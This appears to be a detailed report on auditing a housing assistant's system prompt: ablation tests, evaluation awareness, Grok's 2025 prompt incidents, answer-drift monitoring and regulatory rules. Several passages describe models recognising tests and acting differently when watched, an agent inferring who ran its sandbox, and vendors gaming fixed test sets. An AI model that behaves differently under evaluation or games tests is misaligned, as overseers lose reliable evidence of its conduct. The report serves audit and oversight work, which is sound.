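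These experiments used long hacking exercises, and nobody has shown that a housing assistant would react to a test in the same way. But 200 neatly written questions, each about a pair of conflicting pages, don't look much like ordinary use either.

### Why the off condition can look artificial

Switching the prompt off can make it easier for the model to recognise a test. In live use, the housing model always receives a role, a date, a list of tools and the vendor's instructions. Without them, it receives only a tidy question and two contradictory documents, as it might in a benchmark. An odd placebo, such as instructions about office supplies, could have a similar effect.

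If the model recognises the test more often in one condition than in the other, the comparison measures that difference as well as the effect of the prompt. With invented rates:

| | Prompt on | Prompt off | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance when the model doesn't recognise a test | 90% | 61% | 29 points |
| Compliance when it does | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| Share of questions on which it recognises a test | Two-thirds | Nine-tenths | – |
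| Compliance the auditor measures | 96% | 91.6% | 4.4 points |

The auditor would conclude that the service meets the 95% requirement and barely needs its prompt. In ordinary use, the service would fall five points short of the requirement, and removing the prompt would lower compliance by another 29 points.

A neutral default reduces this problem because it keeps the role, date and tools in place. The questions should also look like real ones, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that with more realistic scenarios, models were close to chance at telling tests from real use. But in tests that included Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI found that every model could reliably tell the two apart when asked, so an auditor can't assume that realistic questions have passed for real use.

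Assistants that use tools have more ways to find out that they are being audited. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which the institute ran an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. The housing auditor should check that account names, file names and web addresses in the test copy don't reveal the audit.

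### Checking against ordinary use

The best remedy is to collect some of the evidence when neither the vendor nor the model can tell that an audit is under way. With the agency's permission, testers can open ordinary accounts and ask a few questions a day over several weeks, from different places and in different languages. This way they can test the service only with the system prompt on, but that is the condition the contract covers.

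The auditor can also score real conversations from the server logs, with personal details removed. People first have to find the conversations in which official pages conflicted. They should search the full page index for conflicts, because the pages that reached the model may omit one. Comparing three rates then helps to locate a problem:

| Test copy, auditor's questions | Live service, same questions from ordinary accounts | Live service, real users' questions | Likely explanation |
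|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 96% | No sign of a gap |
| 96% | 90% | 90% | The live configuration differs, or the service treats the auditor differently |
| 96% | 96% | 90% | The model recognises the auditor's questions, or real questions are harder |

To separate the two explanations in the last row, the auditor can compare written and real questions about the same pair of pages.

Small samples can't reliably show whether the two groups differ. With 100 independent answers in each group, the difference between 96% and 90% has a 95% interval from −1 to 13 points, which includes zero. With 400 in each, the interval is 2.5 to 9.5 points, which is good evidence of a real difference.

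If the logs include the model's written reasoning, the auditor can search it for mentions of a test. A mention is informative, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A housing answer that hides a conflict should therefore count as a failure, even if the question looked artificial.

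### Grok's two prompt failures in 2025

Even an accurate result can be out of date within hours. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted a few hours.

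xAI gave its explanation on May 16, as The Decoder (2025) reported, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. heise online found that they consisted mainly of technical instructions for handling requests. They didn't include the altered version.

The person who made the change bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources.

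Less than two months after those promises, Grok published the extremist posts described earlier. xAI blamed a fault in the surrounding code that lasted 16 hours. If that is correct, requiring approval for every edit to the prompt might not have prevented the posts.

An annual audit would almost certainly miss a fault like this. A brief test at a random time each week would have about a 10% chance of falling within a given 16-hour period, and a daily test about a 67% chance. The vendor can catch changes to the prompt text sooner by hashing the fixed part of every assembled prompt and comparing the result with the approved hash. It also needs to monitor the answers, because a new model or filter can change them while the prompt stays the same.

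### Monitoring the answers

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, developed a cheap way to do this. The monitor regularly gives the service the same requests and measures simple features of each answer, such as its word count, its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. For each feature, it then compares the new answers with an earlier set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

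D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of answers that score x or less on the feature. If D is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the monitor raises an alarm. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can detect answers becoming more varied even if their average stays the same.

Dima and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 for 3,000 fictional book reviews, then added a line to the system prompt calling it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" and asked for 3,000 more. The line began by telling the model to ignore it. Individual reviews looked normal, but their average tone fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test detected the change easily. A line calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test can detect that something changed, but people still have to find out what it was.

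The method needs a lot of text to detect a change that affects few answers. When the researchers mixed the output of two OpenAI models, testing all the features together reliably detected a shift in 4% of the texts with samples of 11,000, and in 3% with samples of 22,000. It missed smaller shifts. The models are now old, so these figures are only a rough guide to current services.

False alarms are a greater practical problem. If a monitor tests 11 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Dima and colleagues keep this chance at or below 5% by using the Bonferroni correction, the stricter threshold suggested earlier for testing 30 instructions.

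That correction covers only one round of testing, so a monitor that runs every day could still raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the vendor confirms each alarm with a fresh set of answers before acting on it, the expected number falls to about one, though this adds a short delay.

As with the shuffling test, a detected change may not affect compliance, and questions on subjects outside the policy can miss a change that does. The housing monitor should therefore include conflict questions, and after a confirmed alarm, people should score the answers against the policy. Some of the questions should change regularly. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers might otherwise optimise for a fixed set while behaviour outside it gets worse.

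### Changes that call for a new test

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for new disclosure or testing: a large change in what a model can do or refuses to do, a measurable drift in its answers, and a change to any component of the service. Their components include routing rules and the amount of computing power each answer may use, as well as prompts and filters. For the housing contract, the triggers could be:

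| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The system prompt, or the code that assembles it | Compliance with the new prompt; the effect of the line if its wording or surrounding text changed |
| The model's version, training, precision or host | Both conditions, because the earlier prompt effect may no longer hold |
| Filters, tools or routing rules | The complete service, and the prompt with each changed safeguard on and off |
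| The page index or search settings | Compliance on new conflicts, and false alarms where pages agree |
| A new language or group of users | Compliance for that language or group |
| A confirmed monitoring alarm, or a cluster of complaints | Compliance first; both conditions if it has fallen |

A vendor that edits its prompt every day can't commission a full audit each time. It could automatically run a fixed set of conflict questions before each edit goes live and send the answers to the auditor. The auditor would repeat the full on-off comparison when the model changes.

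## What regulators ask for and what they could accept

None of the main official documents on system prompts requires a provider to switch the prompt off and compare the answers. Neumann and colleagues looked for policy texts that deal explicitly with system-level instructions and found only eight, from the US, the EU, the UK, Singapore and Australia. Several of them treat the prompt mainly as something to document or as a security weakness. The UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, tells public bodies to document their system prompts along with their models and data. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans to control changes to its prompts in a trial that uses language models to evaluate procurement applications.

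### What the current rules require

The US government deals with system prompts through its purchasing rules. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register in July 2025, directs the budget office to let vendors meet one requirement, transparency about ideological judgements, by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. An agency can learn from these disclosures what the vendor asked of the model, but not whether the answers are neutral. The provision also doesn't cover acknowledging uncertainty, the duty in the housing example, because the order places that duty under truth-seeking.

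The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. An agency that invites bids for a language model must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. System prompts are only on a further list for agencies that decide they need more information. That entry is relevant to the housing contract because it specifically mentions instructions on what to do when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". The results of bias evaluations are a separate entry, so an agency could ask for one without the other. The memorandum lapses on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

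The memorandum gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation. The prompts in these pairs are user requests. A tester might ask for a speech praising one party's tax plan, then for a speech praising the other's, and check whether the two are equally thorough. This isn't an on-off comparison because the system prompt stays on throughout, so the test can reveal a slant but not its cause. The memorandum also allows agencies to ask for tools that compare a model's outputs. With the vendor's cooperation, an agency could use such a tool to run an on-off comparison, but it isn't required to.

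The Energy Department applied the memorandum in an acquisition letter of May 8, 2026. The letter adds a clause to contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase, except for the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If a contractor doesn't correct a failure, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

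The contractor must also provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A summary might satisfy that wording, but an auditor who wants to delete one line needs the exact text. The clause requires advance notice of important changes to the model, its training data, safety policies or content moderation, but that list doesn't include system prompts, so a vendor could argue that it was free to edit the housing line without telling anyone.

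The department's letter defines truth-seeking as the executive order does, including the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but the contract clause defines it as being "oriented toward" factual and accurate outputs "with documented limitations". A contractor could state in a manual that its assistant sometimes misses conflicts between official pages, and argue that this satisfies the clause even if the assistant never mentions a conflict to a user. An agency that cares about the answers should therefore put its own rule in the contract and specify how often the assistant must follow it. The letter allows this, because it tells contracting officers to set minimum standards for accuracy and performance.

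The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 7. Under the proposal, AI companies that distort answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving consumers. The FTC reasons that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to "aim to give truthful and accurate outputs", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a company could avoid the problem by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts other objectives first. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC has not announced a final version.

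An on-off comparison could help in a case of this kind because it can show that a prompt steers the answers, but it can't show that the answers without the prompt are the accurate ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a related point in comments to the FTC (EFF 2026). It said that a language model is accurate, in the strictest technical sense, when it matches the patterns of the text it learned from, and those patterns need not match the facts. For example, Service A, the housing assistant, hides conflicts in 39% of its answers with its prompt off, and it is more truthful with the prompt on.

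The EU's rules apply to the developers of the most capable models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but regulators will use it as a benchmark even for developers that haven't signed. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a description of how it intends the model to behave, covering the model's principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse and "the system prompt".

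The same model can run under many system prompts, and the Code doesn't specify which one it means. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, contained an instruction about non-partisan answers that its API prompt lacked. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a signatory must submit the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, because the AI Office needs them to judge whether the developer's safeguards suit the risks. This is one researcher's interpretation and has no official force. Chan also doubts that the Code generally covers prompts written by other companies. If it doesn't, the housing vendor, which rents its model, would have nothing to submit.

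Chan suggests three ways for the AI Office to check that the submitted prompts are in use: asking the developer, comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and requesting records of how the developer prevents unauthorised changes. These checks would not test how the prompts affect the service's answers. Neumann and colleagues add that the Code does not require a version history or a new evaluation when a prompt changes.

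Singapore comes closest to asking for an on-off comparison. Its draft *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*, released for consultation in June 2025, proposes testing how system prompts affect behaviour such as disclosing data or filtering too much. A tester would need to compare at least two versions of the prompt to measure that. But the draft is guidance, which providers don't have to follow.

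| Document | Force | On system prompts | On testing the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, July 2025 | Binds federal agencies | Disclosure can satisfy the duty to be transparent about ideological judgements | Evaluations are another way to satisfy it |
| US budget office memorandum, December 2025 | Binds federal agencies until December 2027 | Optional request | Optional request for bias evaluations and benchmark scores |
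| US Energy Department letter, May 2026 | Binds contractors through a clause | Description on request | Bias tests and a yearly check |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | Proposal | Concerns undisclosed steering by any method | Sets no test |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Voluntary | Text goes to the AI Office and to evaluators | Evaluations of serious risks, with no set test of the prompt's effect |
| Singapore guide, June 2025 | Draft guidance | Proposes testing their effect | Covers data disclosure and over-filtering, among other behaviour |

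### Could a regulator certify the text?

Lin and colleagues suggest that auditors in their confidential review could score each prompt against standard criteria and issue a certificate if it passes. The public would see whether the product was certified, and a developer whose prompt failed would receive a list of corrections.

They tested the scoring themselves. A language model picked out passages that might help or harm users, trained annotators checked its choices, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as harmful only if all three agreed. The paper's headline mentions 3,249 instructions, but the final data contain 1,818 distinct passages. Some passages received more than one label, and 74 of the 2,420 labels, or 3%, were for harmful instructions. The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed texts, so some may differ from what the products ran.

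Reading the system prompt is the best way to find a harmful instruction that rarely applies. Suppose the housing prompt told the assistant not to mention the ombudsman, and this mattered in one conversation in a thousand. A test with 630 randomly chosen live questions would include no such conversation about 53% of the time. Someone reading the prompt would find the line in minutes. The WhatsApp instruction about regulators was this kind of instruction.

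The same method is much weaker as proof of good behaviour. If Services A and C both contained the line about conflicting pages, a certifier would give them the same credit, although A complies in 96% of cases and C in 70%. Service B might lose credit by deleting a line it doesn't need. The lowest scores in the audit went to products with short prompts, largely because those prompts contained few protective instructions. But Anthropic's cuts to Claude Code's prompt suggest that a shorter prompt isn't necessarily worse.

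The audit also excludes instructions that define a product's basic function. The housing assistant's instruction "Retrieve the newest official page" would probably be excluded, even though it could keep every conflict out of the model's input.

Lin and colleagues cite two legal cases that show when the text of a system prompt matters. A Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison for having "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of a companion app, so the text was central to the case against them. In the other case, a customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal ruled that the company hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that better instructions could have reduced the harm. They might have, but a well-written prompt would not have helped a customer who still received the false answer.

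A regulator could use certification to reject prompts that contain even one harmful instruction, but finding a helpful instruction in a prompt is a poor reason to accept the service.

### Can disclosure replace testing?

Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a company satisfies a disclosure rule with a carefully worded prompt while nobody checks what the service does. They want regulators to pair any rule about a prompt's text with an evaluation of the prompt's effects, and companies to test prompts against clear thresholds before release. They also oppose standard wording unless it has proved reliable across different systems. The coding experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues supports this objection, since a regulator that prescribed the prohibition it tested would have got very different results from two Claude models.

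Even if models score high on average for following system prompts, a service can still break its own prompt one time in three, and nobody could identify that service by reading its prompt. This problem remains even though a defender of disclosure could argue that the evidence for this distrust is ageing. The 287 papers date from 2022 to 2025, and the review sorts their claims by subject and by whether they favour system prompts, without weighing the strength of each experiment. Training like that of Guo and colleagues has since made models better at following the operator's text.

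The review's criticism of the US memorandum is less convincing. The memorandum's list of evaluations doesn't include system prompts, and Neumann and colleagues infer from this that its writers assumed reading the prompt was enough. The writers may instead have thought that agencies should judge a service by its answers. The list includes test results, and an agency that requested them would learn more about compliance than one that requested only the prompt.

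Behavioural tests also have problems. They cost more than reading the system prompt, models can distinguish them from ordinary use, and a vendor can train on the questions. An auditor also needs the prompt's text to design an ablation. The agency should therefore start with disclosure and follow it with testing.

Evidence that is easy to verify can weaken accountability. Checking a hash gives a clear yes or no, whereas deciding whether an answer hides a conflict takes judgement. If the agency pays the vendor for a matching hash, the vendor will make sure the hash matches. When the assistant misleads someone, the vendor can then prove that the approved prompt was running. Neumann and colleagues describe this danger as regulating "what is legible rather than what is operational".

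Giving up verification would be worse, because the agency would have to take the vendor's word for which prompt had run. The contract can prevent the misuse more simply by stating that proof of the configuration never excuses a low compliance rate.

### Reports from the developer

Chan proposes that developers report how well their models follow their published rulebooks. For each behaviour in the rulebook, the developer would give a test result or explain why it has none. It would continue publishing results after release and keep a list of serious violations. It would also describe internal processes, such as which employee is responsible for compliance and whether staff can report violations safely. In time, attestation could let outsiders confirm that the live system prompt matches the published one.

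These reports would come from the company, which has the most to gain from a good result, and Chan accepts that outsiders may struggle to verify them. A written process is still useful because an auditor can compare it with what the company did. No set of test questions would show the agency, for example, that the housing vendor promised two approvals for every edit but has records of only one.

Chan also doubts that a reader could tell what a score of 95% means, or whether 98% from another developer is better, since each may have used its own test. A buyer can solve this by giving all bidders the same questions and scoring rule.

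The proposal is mainly for the companies that build models, but Chan thinks rulebooks from the businesses that deploy them could be more useful. A developer of general-purpose models is unlikely to have a rule about conflicting pages on housing support, while the vendor knows such pages exist and has a customer who cares about them.

### An evidence file for the housing assistant

The agency could ask the vendor for a single file that keeps the evidence for each claim separate. It should begin with the claim itself, in words that a test can refute:

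"From February 1 to April 30, when official pages conflict or leave a gap, the assistant tells the user so in at least 95% of its answers."

The claim should include the scoring rule, the number of questions and who has the burden of proof. If the vendor has to prove compliance using 630 independent questions, the number suggested earlier for a service with a true compliance rate of 97%, at least 608 answers must comply. The agency should also limit false alarms on questions where the pages agree.

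The vendor should supply its prompt template, the code that assembles the prompt, any instructions to filters or search tools, and the complete text of a random sample of live requests. Each version needs a hash, the dates it was live, the name of the person who approved it and the reason for the change. If the model's developer won't disclose its own instructions, the file should list them as unknown so that nobody mistakes the vendor's text for all the instructions the model receives.

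**Results with the prompt on** determine whether the service meets the 95% requirement. They should include answers to a smaller set of questions asked through ordinary accounts, to check that the test copy behaves like the live service.

The ablation should be the clause placebo, which swaps the policy line in the system prompt for an unrelated one. The test should be run with the output filter on and then off. The file should also include a positive control and the largest effect that the vendor and the agency agreed before the test to treat as negligible.

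If removing the policy line from the system prompt hardly changes compliance, the vendor should give a reason that the auditor can test. If the vendor credits the output filter, compliance should fall when both the line and the filter are off. If it credits another instruction that repeats the rule, removing both instructions should lower compliance. If it credits training, an earlier checkpoint of the model should depend more on the prompt. Saying that the model is already very good isn't enough, because no test result could contradict it.

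**Raw outputs.** The file should contain every question, the retrieved pages, the answers in each condition and each scorer's verdict. It should also list every run, including abandoned ones. If the vendor can run five tests and submit only the best, a service with a true rate of exactly 95% has about a 23% chance of passing, compared with 5% for a single test.

**Independent replication.** Someone the vendor didn't choose should write new questions and score the answers by the same rule. Suppose the vendor reports 611 good answers out of 630 (97%) and the replicator finds 186 out of 200 (93%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 7.8 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The agency should withhold approval until someone finds the cause, which may be that the vendor's questions were easier.

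The file should list the changes that make its results out of date and require a retest. The Energy Department's clause is a useful starting point, but the housing contract should name the system prompt, the filters and the page index.

| Item | What it can support | What should defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | What the vendor has to prove | The vendor changed the claim or scoring rule after seeing results |
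| Prompt stack with versions | The line existed and was in use on the stated dates | A live request from those dates lacks the line or contains an undisclosed instruction |
| Results with the prompt on | The service met the required rate on questions like these | Fewer than 608 good answers out of 630, or a clearly lower rate from ordinary accounts |
| Ablation with controls | The line changes the answers of this model | The unrelated line produces the same rate, or the positive control fails |
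| Explanation of a null effect | Why the answers remain good without the line | A change that the explanation predicts doesn't happen |
| Raw outputs | The scores are correct and complete | Missing runs, or a second scoring that reverses the verdict |
| Independent replication | The result doesn't depend on the vendor's questions or scorers | A clearly lower rate on new questions |
| Triggers for retesting | The results still describe the current service | A listed change without a new test |

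Failing one item doesn't always make the whole file unacceptable. If the ablation finds no effect, the vendor can no longer claim that its prompt line works, but the service may still meet the contract. No other item, however, can make up for a low compliance rate with the prompt on. An undisclosed instruction in a live request also casts doubt on the test results, since the auditor may have tested a different service from the live one.

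### How much to demand

Asking every vendor for all eight items would be wasteful, and Neumann and colleagues also advise against blanket requirements. The agency should choose according to what the contract demands (a result, a specified control or the absence of deliberate bias) and how much harm a bad answer could do:

| The contract demands | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| A result: 95% of answers admit a conflict | Claim, prompt versions, results with the prompt on, raw outputs, triggers | Add independent replication, questions from ordinary accounts and an ablation |
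| A control: a working instruction about conflicts | Prompt versions, a sample of live requests, one ablation | Add the filter-off test, an explanation of any null effect and, where available, attestation |
| No deliberate bias | Prompt versions with the history of edits; prompt-pair tests | Add ablations of suspect lines, messages about why staff made each edit, and relevant training records |

The ablation appears in the top right-hand cell because, when the stakes are high, a buyer needs to know how badly the service would fail if it lost its prompt. When less is at stake, the agency could spend the same money on more questions with the prompt on.

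The Energy Department's letter offers a workable definition of high stakes. Under it, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's access to housing. Before the contract begins, such a system needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, a legal review, and approval from the department's cybersecurity staff. An assistant that only explains official guidance might not count as high-impact, but it would if council staff began to decide claims based on its answers, even if the model and the prompt stayed the same. The Office of Management and Budget notes that models open to the public may need more documentation.

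### Cost and trade secrets

Scoring the answers is a manageable amount of work. At two minutes per answer, two people who each score all 630 of the vendor's answers need 42 hours between them. An ablation with 400 of the same questions, asked once in each condition, produces 800 drafts, which one person can score in about 27 hours. Two people who each score the replicator's 200 answers need about 13 more hours between them. The total is about 82 hours, or two working weeks for one person, plus some time to rescore the drafts that the filter changes.

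Writing the questions probably costs more. Someone has to find pages that conflict and confirm that they do. At 15 minutes each, the 830 questions would take over 200 hours. Agencies that buy similar assistants could share this cost, but a shared set leaks more easily. A vendor that trained on it would get a misleadingly high score. The agencies could keep the current questions secret and publish each set when they retire it, so that outsiders can check the work.

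Secrecy about the prompt is harder to judge. Lin and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons for it, since a prompt can contain design ideas that competitors would copy and details that attackers could use. Outsiders can often extract the general content of a prompt anyway, which weakens the security argument, though an exact copy is still more useful to them than a rough one.

An auditor can still read the prompt in confidence and run the ablation on the vendor's own test copy, so the text never has to leave the company. The vendor can publish a hash of the prompt, along with the claim, the number of questions and the results. The agency doesn't need the model's weights for any of the basic tests, which fits the US advice against demanding them. Chan points out that a document for a government client can also contain details that a company would remove from a public version.

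A vendor might still refuse to show its prompt to anyone. If the contract requires only a result, the agency could accept the service based on its answers, but it should test more often because it won't see edits to the prompt. If the contract requires a specified instruction, the agency should reject the bid because it can't check that the instruction exists.
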